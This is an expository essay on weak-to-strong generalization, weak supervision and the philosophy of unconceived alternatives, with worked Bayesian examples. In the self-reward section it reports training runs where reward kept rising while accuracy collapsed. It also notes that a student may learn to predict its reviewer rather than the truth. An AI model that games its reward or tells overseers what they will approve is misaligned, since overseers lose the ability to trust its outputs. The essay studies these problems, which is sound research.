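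*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an example in which the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, and the supervisor is a pair of keyword rules. The rules label a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. Otherwise the review gets no label. The rules cover only 6% of reviews and make obvious mistakes, such as counting a complaint about "an incredible burden" as praise.

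Lang and colleagues trained two students on these labels. One was a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. The other was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that each classified correctly.

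| Reviews | Keyword rules | Bag-of-words student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, with a keyword label | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Positive, with a keyword label | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Negative, no label | – | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Positive, no label | – | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All reviews | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |
| All reviews, after training on true labels | – | 84.9 | 89.4 |

The bag-of-words student copied the rules exactly and called all remaining reviews negative. A large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else fits the labels. The student could have represented a much better rule, since it reached 84.9% when trained on true labels, but nothing in the keyword labels favoured that rule.

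The SentenceBERT student saw identical labels, so the difference must come from the student. A linear classifier on SentenceBERT's embeddings could not exactly single out the reviews that contain a particular word, and the closest fit it found was something broader, mostly sentiment. The student improved on the supervisor in both of the ways that Lang and colleagues set out to explain. It was more accurate than the supervisor's labels on the reviews that had them, which is called pseudolabel correction, and it did well on reviews the supervisor never labelled, which is called coverage expansion.

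### Neighbourhoods, expansion and robustness

To explain these effects, Lang and colleagues give each item x a neighbourhood N(x), a set of similar items. For a review, this could be its paraphrases. A student is robust at x if it gives x and all its neighbours the same answer.

They then need the correctly labelled items to have enough wrongly labelled neighbours. For two sets of items A and B, (c, q)-expansion holds if every subset U of B that makes up more than a fraction q of B satisfies

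P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B).

This means that the share of A made up of neighbours of U is more than c times the share of B made up of U. To explain pseudolabel correction, let B be the correctly labelled reviews of one true class and A the wrongly labelled reviews of that class. If c is 0.8, any half of the correctly labelled reviews has more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones among its paraphrases. The theorem requires this only of sets that the student could produce, which consist of correctly labelled reviews that the student classifies correctly and robustly.

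The argument is that a student that fits most of the labels is right about most of the correctly labelled reviews. Many wrongly labelled reviews are paraphrases of these. A robust student gives paraphrases the same answer, so it gets the wrongly labelled ones right and contradicts their labels. To reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, it would have to get the correctly labelled paraphrases wrong too, and so disagree with even more labels.

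Let α be the supervisor's error rate on the labelled items of one class, δ the share of them on which the student disagrees with the label, and ν the share on which it is not robust. Then

student's error ≤ [2α/(1 − 2α)]·ν + δ + α(1 − 3c/2).

The theorem holds if q is below ¾(1 − 2α) and the share of items on which the student either disagrees with the label or is not robust is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4. Without expansion, we could only show that the student's error is at most δ + α, since every mistake either departs from the label or copies a wrong one. When c exceeds 2/3, the last term of the theorem's bound becomes negative, and that bound can fall below the supervisor's own error rate.

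For negative reviews, the supervisor's error α was 0.11, δ was 0.12 in the worst of five training runs, and the estimate of c was 0.848. If we ignore ν, as Lang and colleagues do, the bound on the student's error is 0.12 + 0.11(1 − 1.272), or 0.09, which is lower than the supervisor's error. A tighter version of the theorem gives 0.05, and the student's actual error was at most 0.04. For positive reviews, α was 0.33 and c was only 0.497. The bound was 0.37, higher than the supervisor's error, and the student did not reliably improve on the supervisor, with an error of 0.35 in its worst run. The bound was therefore below the supervisor's error only for the class where the student reliably improved.

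A second theorem covers unlabelled reviews, which must have neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. It bounded the error at 0.37 for negative reviews and 0.33 for positive ones, and the worst observed errors were 0.16 and 0.29, respectively. Both theorems also have versions for students that agree with most of an item's neighbours rather than all of them. These versions need a stricter form of expansion but are more realistic, because hardly any trained model is robust to every paraphrase.

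### What the labels cannot confirm

An overseer can measure δ by comparing the student's answers with the labels, and ν by giving the student paraphrases. But α and c depend on which labels are wrong, which can't be read from the labels themselves.

The theorems assume that α is below one half in every class. This is the better-than-chance assumption that ruled out the mirror image, applied to each class separately. If a supervisor mislabels most items of some kind, a student that gives neighbouring items similar labels will tend to lose the few right answers and keep the wrong ones.

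Expansion can also fail when the supervisor is usually right. Suppose the reviewer of drug answers has never heard of a particular interaction between two drugs, and so mislabels every question about them, however it is phrased. The neighbours of a mislabelled question are its paraphrases, so none of them is correctly labelled. If all the reviewer's mistakes are of this sort, c is zero, the bound is no better than δ + α, and a robust student will copy those mistakes. One could choose wider neighbourhoods, say by grouping drugs that act on the same enzyme, but would need pharmacological evidence to know whether such drugs share the same true answer.

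The errors of keyword rules are unusually easy to correct because they are scattered among similar reviews that the rules label correctly. This happens because changing one word in a review can change its label without changing its sentiment. A knowledgeable person's errors are probably less scattered, because they often come from a false belief that affects every question on a topic.

Lang and colleagues prove that expansion can be checked from finite data. With high probability, the expansion estimated from a sample exceeds the true expansion by no more than a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. However, the sample has to include each item's true label, because the sets in question are the items that the supervisor got right and wrong. The check also requires finding neighbours between these two sets. To do this, they generated paraphrases with language models and discarded any that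 a classifier trained on the true labels judged to have changed sentiment. Finding the set with the worst expansion is intractable, so they retrained the student five times on random subsets of the data and took the lowest estimate, which could miss a worse set.

An overseer with that many true labels could train on them directly, which in this example gives 89.4% instead of 81.8%. Lang and colleagues use the check to show that the assumption holds on a real task, not as a step in training. To rely on the result for a different task where nobody has the true labels, one must assume that the supervisor's errors are arranged in a similar way.

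Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that unlabelled data cannot show in general whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Part of their example is simple enough to work through. Each input consists of three fair coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. A supervisor outputs 2u + z + v. The student can represent only u and z, so it learns to output 2u + z. Consider two possible truths:

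- If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor's mean squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 and the student's is 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25.
- If the truth is −½u − v, the supervisor's is 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 and the student's is 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25.

The student drops v from the supervisor's output, which is a mistake in the first case and a correction in the second. The inputs, the supervisor's outputs and the student are the same in both, so in one of the two cases, any procedure that uses no true labels will be wrong at least half the time about whether the student has improved on the supervisor. Li and Cai prove this for squared error and for students whose output depends linearly on the labels, but a general method would have to work in these simple cases too. Whether the student has outdone the supervisor can therefore itself be a permanent tie when the only labels come from the supervisor.

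### Advantages that other theories assume

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) gives the student a better architecture than its supervisor's. The supervisor is a linear network, the student is a small nonlinear one, and the data contain easy and hard signals. In a picture of a dog, the face might be easy and the tail hard. The supervisor does no better than chance on pictures with only hard signals. When a picture contains both, the supervisor labels it correctly because of the face, and the student can learn from such pictures what the tail indicates. The theorem requires enough of these pictures. When data are abundant, the student reaches almost zero error on new items while it still disagrees with some of the labels. In the paper's experiments, training the student further until it fitted every label brought its error back close to the supervisor's.

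Zeinalpour and Najafi show that the student needs no such advantage. Their supervisor and student are linear models of the same size, trained by the same rule until they fit their data exactly. When the number of supervisor labels, m, is smaller than the number of parameters, the student has too little information to copy the supervisor completely, and what it fails to copy may be mostly noise or mostly signal. To outdo the supervisor, the student needs enough labels to learn the signal but not so many that it also inherits the noise. Which values of m lead to improvement depends on how the inputs vary and how noisy the supervisor's own training data were. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding supervisor-labelled examples also eventually removed the student's gain.

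Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the gain to the disagreement between student and supervisor, which they call misfit:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε.

The residual ε vanishes if the student's output equals the average output of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. In one regression example, they prove that a large enough student comes arbitrarily close to this average. Averaging removes errors that vary from one possible supervisor to another, such as those from an unlucky training sample. An error that all of them would make therefore remains, just as the outdated reference list misled every reviewer who used it.

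For large language models, the most relevant advantage is pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained each on a smaller model's judgments of which responses were more helpful or harmless. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones did, and then the improvement levelled off. Within each family, the students differed only in how much pretraining they had received, so this is good evidence that pretraining can supply what the labels lack. The tests covered only two preference tasks, and the students were linear classifiers on top of the frozen models.

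Their mathematical model treats pretraining as finding the direction along which the data vary most, and assumes that this direction is close to the one that separates right from wrong. Pretraining does not determine which end of the direction is "right". The supervisor's labels determine that, and they pick the correct end if the supervisor is better than chance. Further training then brings the student closer to the truth only until the supervisor's systematic bias prevents more improvement.

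### Rewards that carry no information

A more extreme test of the prior removes all information from the supervision. Gupta and Joshi review experiments in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning with random rewards. A random reward is equally likely for right and wrong answers, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Yet the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on the true answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

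Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for the gain. The original experimenters attribute it to clipping, a limit on how far each training step can change the model's probabilities. In their account, clipping amplifies habits the model already has, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code happens to help on these problems. Others suspect contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that clipping has too small an effect to matter and that the gain depends on the model's strength, and it reports gains on models outside the Qwen family.

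Contamination most directly explains the failure on a newer competition, but it doesn't easily explain the gains on other models, if those hold up. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. In all three explanations, the improvement comes from something the model had before the rewards began. If contamination is the cause, the evidence pretraining supplied was just the questions themselves and perhaps their answers.

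### Learning from one's own majority vote

A model can also act as its own supervisor. It answers a question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and various others the rest of the time. The right answer is the most common, so training makes it more frequent. If the first two percentages are swapped, training makes the wrong answer more frequent. Choosing the most common answer adds no evidence about the question beyond what the model already had.

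Gupta and Joshi report that rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer works on small sets of problems. In one study, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards were correct, even though only 37% of the majority answers were. When the majority answer to a hard problem is wrong but the model's answers are scattered, most of the wrong answers don't match it and correctly earn nothing. The few that match are wrongly rewarded. Gupta and Joshi also warn that contamination casts doubt on every result for this model on that competition.

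Longer training on larger sets goes badly. In one study, every reward a model derived from its own outputs eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. In another study, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. An overseer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. Average accuracy can also mislead. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, while average single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. Occasional checks against an outside source prevent much of this damage.

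### Is a pretrained prior evidence?

One reply is that a pretrained student's prior is itself evidence. Bayes' theorem supports this, since the posterior odds after one body of evidence are the prior odds for the next. Take again the drug combination that is either safe or dangerous in a way the reviewer always misses. Suppose the pretraining text contains reports of patients who fell ill after taking both drugs, and such reports are 50 times more probable if the combination is dangerous. A student that started with even odds and made full use of the reports would reach odds of 50 to 1 for danger before it saw the first label. The reviewer's labels have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they leave those odds unchanged. The case reports therefore break the tie, just as the hospital's records would.

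But this depends on what the text contains. If the interaction came to light after the pretraining data were collected, the text can't help. If most of the text repeats the outdated advice that the reviewers learned, the student's prior and the labels will share the same error, and the overseer may count it as two pieces of evidence. This is a serious worry when the supervisor is also a language model, since Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from three companies often made the same errors. Li and Cai cite experiments by Goel and colleagues in which a student's gain depended on both the supervisor's accuracy and how far the student's strengths complemented the supervisor's. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models were trained on wrong labels taken from the models' own mistakes. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of these labels grew, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points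 at 100%.

Even a student whose pretraining included the right evidence may not use it. Pretraining text contains many facts about drugs, but also many examples of how reviewers judge answers about them. A student can therefore draw on it either to answer correctly or to predict the reviewer, and wherever the reviewer errs, training on the labels favours predicting the reviewer.

An overseer cannot assume that a pretrained student is right whenever it disagrees with a label. With only two possible answers, every disagreement either corrects a wrong label or overturns a right one. On negative film reviews, the SentenceBERT student disagreed with up to 12% of the labels and was 6 points more accurate than the rules that produced them, so roughly three in four of its disagreements were corrections. On positive reviews, it disagreed with up to 29% and was only 2 points more accurate, so it overturned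 almost as many right labels as it corrected wrong ones. Lang and colleagues could measure this difference because they had the true label of every review.

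## What if nobody has thought of the right answer?

When a question has more than two possible answers, the student and the supervisor can disagree and both be wrong. For example, if patients on a ward have abnormal blood results, the student may blame one drug and the supervisor another when the cause is something neither has considered.

Duhem was warning about this possibility when he remarked that light might be neither particles nor waves. He contrasted physics with geometry, where two contradictory theorems leave no third possibility, so refuting one proves the other. John Stuart Mill went further in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allowing for perhaps a thousand more hypotheses, as possible as the known ones, that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

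The reasoning at risk is eliminative inference, in which we list the possible explanations, rule out all but one, and accept the one left. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth is guilty, provided the list is complete. We can often be sure we have listed every suspect in a secluded manor, but it is much harder to be sure we have listed every possible theory of matter or heredity.

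### A predicament that keeps coming back

An unconceived alternative is a hypothesis that fits the evidence as well as the accepted one but that nobody has yet thought of. Kyle Stanford argued in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) that such alternatives undermine our best scientific theories, and he developed the argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He does not rely on permanent ties between theories, since he thinks philosophers have found few convincing examples. A transient tie is enough to put a theory in doubt if there is probably one whenever we ask whether to believe a theory. Stanford calls this predicament "recurrent" and "transient" because each tie may end but a new one takes its place.

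Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science, in what he calls the New Induction. Past scientists repeatedly settled on a theory by eliminating the rivals they could think of, but they failed to think of others that the same evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. Present scientists are probably no better at thinking of alternatives, so our best theories probably have unconceived rivals too. We should therefore not believe those theories insofar as they rest on elimination.

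Stanford's main cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Darwin's theory of pangenesis held that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, called gemmules, which gather in the reproductive organs and produce the same part in the offspring. On this view, the parent's features directly cause the child's. Ruhmkorff (2011) explains in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that Darwin did not consider that hereditary material might be a common cause of both. Francis Galton and August Weismann, who later worked on the problem, overlooked other possibilities. Weismann, for example, did not conceive of a way for specialised cells to keep a full, identical copy of the organism's hereditary information.

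Pangenesis and the common-cause hypothesis both predict that children resemble their parents, so no number of family resemblances could decide between them. They differ over features a parent acquires during life, which gemmules could pass on but unaltered hereditary material could not. The tie was therefore transient, but someone who has thought of only one of the hypotheses has no reason to look for evidence that would decide between them. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, similarly dislikes the word "transient" because nothing guarantees that the deciding evidence will be obtainable, or that anyone will obtain it. Calling a tie transient only when the evidence is obtainable answers the first worry but not the second.

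### Does a doubter have to name the rival?

Many philosophers refuse to give up a theory just because it might have rivals that nobody can describe. Philip Kitcher tells the doubter to "give us a rival explanation", and he will then consider whether it is serious enough to matter. Stanford agrees that the bare possibility of a rival is no reason for doubt, but thinks the historical record is. That seems right as a point about evidence. An auditor who has found errors in every previous set of a company's accounts has reason to distrust the next set before finding an error in it.

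One could also try to show that the list of alternatives is complete. John Norton and John Earman point to cases in which scientists organised the possibilities systematically before eliminating them. According to *Stanford*, Marshall's (2021) seminar handout on the book, Stanford replies that such a list is complete only if the background theory used to draw it up is true, and that this theory may have unconceived rivals of its own.

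Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber object that Stanford's cases concern individuals. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each missed something that the scientific community, though small then, found within a few decades. A larger community with more time might find all the plausible alternatives even if each of its members is bad at finding them. Stanford answers that the space of serious alternatives seems to have no definite boundary, so we can have little confidence that any finite search will exhaust it.

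Ruhmkorff argues that the historical cases don't support this answer. Suppose there are only four plausible theories of heredity, and scientists discover them one at a time, each replacing the last. Each of the first three has unconceived rivals when scientists accept it, and the fourth has none. If there are four hundred plausible theories, the history up to the fourth looks the same. Stanford's sample consists of successive theories of the same phenomena, at most one of which could be true, so it was bound to show a series of replacements. It shows that individual scientists are poor at noticing alternatives, but not how many alternatives remain.

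I find this objection convincing, but it does not justify believing the current theory. Ruhmkorff himself says that someone who infers a theory by elimination still needs some reason to think that no plausible rival is left. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) makes the same demand and argues that science may acquire such evidence in the long run.

### What survives when a better theory arrives

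Chakravartty accepts that scientists miss alternatives but denies that this matters much. Thomson, Rutherford and Bohr held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed that it has negative charge, a property that experimenters could manipulate in detail. Fresnel's equations for the intensity of reflected and refracted light survived in Maxwell's theory, although physicists later abandoned the ether that Fresnel believed in. If the well-tested parts of a theory tend to survive, we can believe those parts without having thought of its successor. Philosophers already needed a reply like this to the older "pessimistic induction", the argument that most successful theories have turned out false and so ours probably will too. Chakravartty therefore calls Stanford's argument a "novel red herring".

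Stanford responds that we learn only in hindsight which parts of a theory survive. Chakravartty replies that detailed causal control is a criterion we can apply in advance, and that the old theories of heredity never met it. The criterion could also help a reviewer. If a patient's blood result returns to normal whenever a drug is stopped and becomes abnormal whenever it is restarted, the drug probably affects the result, whatever the mechanism turns out to be. But the criterion does not support an answer about a combination that nobody has studied in this way.

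Magnus rejects the charge of a red herring. Someone can answer the pessimistic induction by saying that present theories are better tested than past ones, but better testing does not show that present scientists are better at thinking of alternatives. He suggests they would not be, because scientists make progress by working within shared assumptions and would get little done if they had to survey every possibility first.

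He does think that Stanford overreaches in extending the argument to most of fundamental science, because it applies only where a claim depends on eliminating alternatives and nobody has good reason to think the list of alternatives is complete. For example, eclipse observations confirm that the sun's gravity bends starlight, and we can extend that conclusion to other stars without eliminating alternatives. We have to judge case by case whether a claim is vulnerable, and the same goes for a supervisor's judgments.

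### When a failed search is evidence

Some realists argue that very successful theories are unlikely to have equally good rivals, and that today's theories are much more successful than those they replaced. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, credits Michael Devitt with the clearest version of this argument. Devitt's reply to Stanford first appeared as *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?* (2009). But Dellsén thinks the argument begs the question, because Stanford's point was that successful theories of the past had equally good rivals.

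Dellsén asks instead how likely scientists would have been to find a rival if there were one. Take some class of theories. Let p be the share of them that have no equally well-supported rival. Among those that do have one, let s be the share for which somebody has found it. If nobody has found a rival to a particular theory in the class, the probability that it has none is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s)).

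In Dellsén's example, p is 0.2 and s is 0.9, so the probability is 71%. A thorough search can therefore justify confidence even if most theories of this kind have rivals. If s were 0.3, the probability would be 26%, little more than the 20% before the search.

Nobody can measure s directly, but Dellsén lists four things that affect it: how hard the subject is to think about, how willing people are to consider alternatives, how large and skilled the community is, and how long it has worked with the theory. A reviewer with ten minutes to spend on a question about a new drug compares badly with a scientific community on most of these.

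More reviewers help if they would miss different things. Suppose the probability that there is no rival starts at 20%, and each of three reviewers would notice an existing rival half the time. If they do so independently, at least one of them would notice it 87.5% of the time, and the probability that there is no rival rises to 67% when all three find nothing. If they learned from the same textbook and always miss the same rivals, it rises only to 33%, the same as with a single reviewer.

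### Where the right answer can go missing

In supervised learning, there are at least three places from which the right answer may be missing, and each omission needs a different remedy.

The answer format may have no place for the right answer. Suppose that two drugs are safe if the patient takes them twelve hours apart and dangerous if the patient takes them together. The reviewers know this, but their form offers only "safe" and "dangerous". If seven in ten tick "dangerous", the ticks look the same as they would if the combination were always dangerous and three in ten reviewers were mistaken. The tie is permanent if the ticks are the only evidence, even though every reviewer knows the right answer. A comment box would break the tie by letting reviewers explain that the timing matters.

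The supervisor's hypotheses may not include the right answer. A reviewer who has never thought about timing won't mention it, even when given a comment box. Worse, if the student proposes the twelve-hour gap, the reviewer may mark it wrong because it matches neither of the answers they expected.

An overseer's hypotheses about what the student has learned can be incomplete too. Evidence against "give the answer the reviewer would approve" does not establish "give the true answer", because the student may have learned something else, such as giving the answer that appears most often on medical websites.

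The student's hypotheses may omit the right answer even if every label is correct. If the student's input lists a patient's drugs but not when the patient takes them, no rule it can represent will separate the safe cases from the dangerous ones. A more capable model with the same input would do no better. (Omissions can also help, as when the film-review student could not represent its supervisor's keyword rules exactly.)

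### The better of two wrong explanations

A supervisor whose hypotheses omit the truth can still become extremely confident. Return to the ward with the abnormal blood results, and suppose that the supervisor considers only two causes, A and B. If A is at work, each patient tests positive with probability 60%, and if B is at work, with probability 30%. Eighteen of the twenty patients test positive. The likelihood ratio in favour of A is

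(0.6/0.3)¹⁸ × (0.4/0.7)² ≈ 86,000.

Someone who began with even odds should now favour A over B by about 86,000 to 1. But this compares A only with B. If A were the cause, we would expect about 12 positive tests, and the probability of 18 or more would be about 0.4%. If B were the cause, that probability would be about 4 in 100 million. The supervisor has good reason to reject B, and also to suspect that the list is incomplete.

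Suppose that the actual cause is C, which makes 90% of patients test positive. The likelihood ratio of C to A is

(0.9/0.6)¹⁸ × (0.1/0.4)² ≈ 92.

A supervisor who had given C a prior probability of 1%, and split the rest equally between A and B, would now give C about 65%. A supervisor who never thought of C has in effect given it a prior of zero, which Bayes' theorem cannot raise.

One precaution is to reserve some probability for causes that nobody has named. But "some other cause" predicts nothing until we say how it would affect the tests. If the supervisor treats every positive rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely under it, the probability of exactly 18 positives in 20 is 1/21, about 15 times the probability under A. With 10% reserved for other causes and 45% each for A and B, the result raises the probability of "some other cause" to 77%. This doesn't identify C, but it gives the supervisor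 a reason to keep looking.

A poor fit doesn't prove that the list of causes is incomplete. Among a thousand wards where A was the cause, three or four would have results this extreme by chance. If chance isn't the explanation, the error may be in the assumed rates rather than the list, which is Duhem's problem again.

A good fit also doesn't show that the list is complete. If A and the omitted cause would each make 60% of patients test positive, A will fit the results as well as if it were the true cause, and the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. The supervisor then has no statistical sign that a cause is missing.

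Sometimes another feature of the data reveals the misfit. Suppose that each patient is equally likely to have a cause with a 90% positive rate or one with a 30% rate. The average is 60%, so one test per patient gives exactly the results that A predicts. If each patient takes two tests, and the results are independent given the cause, both will be positive for 45% of patients instead of the 36% that A predicts. The overall rate is still 60%, so a supervisor will find the misfit only by also checking how often each patient's two tests agree.

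### What more data does when the truth is missing

If the true hypothesis is on the list, more data will normally bring the supervisor to it. If it is not, updating still converges in most cases, but on the hypothesis that comes closest to predicting the results. For tests with a true positive rate t and a hypothesis that predicts a rate h, the distance is

D = t·ln(t/h) + (1 − t)·ln((1 − t)/(1 − h)),

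which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average amount by which the hypothesis falls short of the truth, per test, in the logarithm of the probability it gives the result. When t is 0.9, the distance is 0.23 for A and 0.79 for B. The log-odds of A against B therefore rise by an average of 0.79 − 0.23, or about 0.57, with every test. After a hundred tests, the odds would typically exceed a billion billion to one in favour of a cause that is not at work.

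A wins in this way whenever the true rate is above roughly 44.7%, and B wins whenever it is below. If the rate were exactly at the dividing point, the odds would keep swinging forever between strong support for A and strong support for B.

The hypothesis that best predicts the test results may not be the one that leads to the best decision. If C calls for the same treatment as B, and the treatment for A does nothing, more tests make the supervisor more confident in the useless treatment.

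### Recognising an answer one could not have found

In the ward example, the results already favoured C over A by 92 to 1, so the supervisor didn't need more tests to prefer C, but did need to think of it. A student can help by proposing C, if the supervisor can recognise a good answer after failing to think of it.

To recognise C, the supervisor must be able to work out what it predicts and must not have ruled it out in advance. Scepticism slows recognition but need not prevent it. If the supervisor considers C a thousand times less probable than A before seeing any tests, the first twenty results still leave the odds at about 11 to 1 against C. A second batch with the same results would make the odds more than 8 to 1 in favour, so for this supervisor the omission is transient. Another supervisor might not understand the proposed mechanism and so have no idea how many positive tests it predicts.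 No result from the same tests will change that supervisor's mind about C. An overseer who lists evidence channels should therefore also ask whether the person reading the results could tell which hypothesis they support.

Ruhmkorff considers the idea that scientists are better at comparing theories than at inventing them. On that view, an accepted theory is much more likely to be replaced by a new theory than by one that scientists had already considered and rejected. Frost-Arnold, in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, points instead to cases in which somebody had explicitly conceived the eventual successor while the old theory still prevailed. He counts these among the strongest historical evidence against realism. They also suggest that experts can fail to accept the better answer even when it is available to them.

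Sometimes people would be justified in not yet accepting the right answer. Magnus asks what physicists in 1785 should have made of special relativity. Everything they had observed moved too slowly for its effects to show, so they could not have shown that it was false. But he argues that by the standards of the time it would have been a mere sceptical fantasy, and that they could reasonably have set it aside. Similarly, a student far more capable than its supervisor could have a right answer that the supervisor has good reason to reject.

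In an argument that Magnus discusses, Peter Lipton held that scientists can compare theories reliably only if their background beliefs are approximately true. This suggests that thinking of the right answer and recognising it are not fully separate skills. A reviewer with the wrong beliefs about how two drugs interact may be unable to do either. In other cases, as with the faulty sign-language captions, the missing knowledge is easy to supply.

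A supervisor can also mistake a wrong new answer for a right one. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot believed he had discovered a new form of radiation, "N-rays", which did not exist. Suppose that 5% of a student's unexpected proposals are right, and that the supervisor accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 such proposals, the supervisor accepts 45 right ones and 95 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the accepted proposals are wrong. A supervisor who responds by accepting fewer unexpected proposals will also reject more of the right ones.

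## Can a tie change from permanent to transient, or back?

Whether a tie is permanent depends on the available evidence channels, and these change over time. In the nineteenth century, some physicians believed that cholera passes from person to person, some that people catch it by inhaling decomposing matter, and some that it is hereditary. *Underdetermination in Science* reports an argument by the philosopher Dana Tulodziecki that physicians could not determine from the data alone which theory was correct before the discovery of the cholera bacterium. Someone who considered only the kinds of data available then might have called the tie permanent.

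### What counts as observable changes

Philosophers call two theories empirically equivalent if they have the same observable consequences, and many have concluded that no future data could favour one over the other. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked this reasoning in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, sets out their three premises: what scientists can observe depends on their knowledge and technology; a theory's predictions usually depend on auxiliary assumptions, as Duhem had argued; and scientists revise those assumptions and add new ones. A theory can therefore gain observable consequences that its rival lacks, so a judgment that two theories are equivalent holds only for a particular state of knowledge.

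Acuña's *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* discusses a thought experiment by Henri Poincaré in which a tie depends on one auxiliary assumption. Flat creatures live on a finite disk that gets colder towards the edge, where it reaches absolute zero. They and their measuring rods shrink in the cold. Because they assume that the rods keep their length, they conclude that they live on an infinite plane where a circle's circumference is always more than 2π times its radius. Then one of them suggests that their world is a finite disk with ordinary geometry, and that everything on it shrinks towards the edge. Both theories fit all their measurements.

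The tie lasts only as long as every rod shrinks in the same proportion. If the creatures found a material that shrank less, rods of the two materials would give different measurements near the edge. Until then, the creatures are in the same position as the reviewers who shared an outdated list.

### Support from a more general theory

Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with identical consequences can differ in how well the evidence supports them. Singh gives their example of continental drift, the theory that every region of the earth once had a different latitude and longitude. Drift implies that every region's climate has changed. It is also supported by the finding that magnetism in old rocks points in a different direction from magnetism in newer ones. That finding indirectly supports the claim about climate, because it supports the theory that implies the claim, even though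 the claim itself implies nothing about magnetism. A rival claim about past climates unconnected to drift would get no such support, even if it made the same predictions about climate.

Conversely, a theory may correctly predict an observation and get no support from it. Suppose someone claims that reading scripture causes puberty in boys, and makes a thousand seven-year-old boys read it for nine years. All of them reach puberty, as predicted, but the likelihood ratio is 1 because they would have done so anyway.

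Indirect support can break a tie about drugs. Suppose that nobody has records of patients who took drugs X and Y together, and that reviewers would call the combination safe whether or not it is. A general theory says that any drug that blocks a certain liver enzyme is dangerous with any drug that the enzyme breaks down. X blocks the enzyme, and the enzyme breaks down Y. Let the theory have a probability of 20%, and let the combination have a 10% chance of being dangerous if the theory is false. The overall probability of danger is then

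0.2 + (0.8)(0.1) = 0.28.

Now suppose that experiments on other drugs give results 20 times more probable if the theory is true. The probability of the theory rises to 5/6, and the probability of danger to

5/6 + (1/6)(0.1) = 0.85.

Nobody has observed a patient who took X with Y. An overseer who considered only the two hypotheses' predictions about that pair would have called the tie permanent. A list of evidence channels should therefore include observations of other items if a theory connects them to the item in question.

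### Can the tie survive in another form?

*Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice* (Acuña and Dieks, 2013) accepts the core of this reasoning but argues that it proves less than Laudan and Leplin claimed. It shows that science has tools that may break a tie, but scientists may never develop the right instrument or general theory. The paper tests the argument on Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity. Lorentz held that light travels through a medium, the ether, and that bodies moving through it contract and their clocks slow down by just enough to hide the motion. Einstein's theory makes the same predictions without the ether. *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory* (Acuña, 2013) argues that evidence can decide between the two theories, although philosophers and historians have usually compared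 them on other grounds.

A different reply is to restate the tie for larger sets of beliefs. Hoefer and Rosenberg, whom Acuña discusses, agree that new auxiliary assumptions or a more general theory can break a tie between ordinary theories. But these have to come from outside the two theories, and nothing is outside a theory that covers all past, present and future observations. Acuña answers that nobody could know that a theory covered all observations, because a new kind of phenomenon might always turn up.

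That resolves the worry for most practical purposes, but ties between smaller bundles of belief are common. For example, a bundle might pair a claim about a drug combination with an assumption about the reviewer. An overseer can break such a tie by testing either part. Evidence that the reviewer misses this kind of danger would remove a reason for thinking the combination safe, though it would not show that the combination is dangerous.

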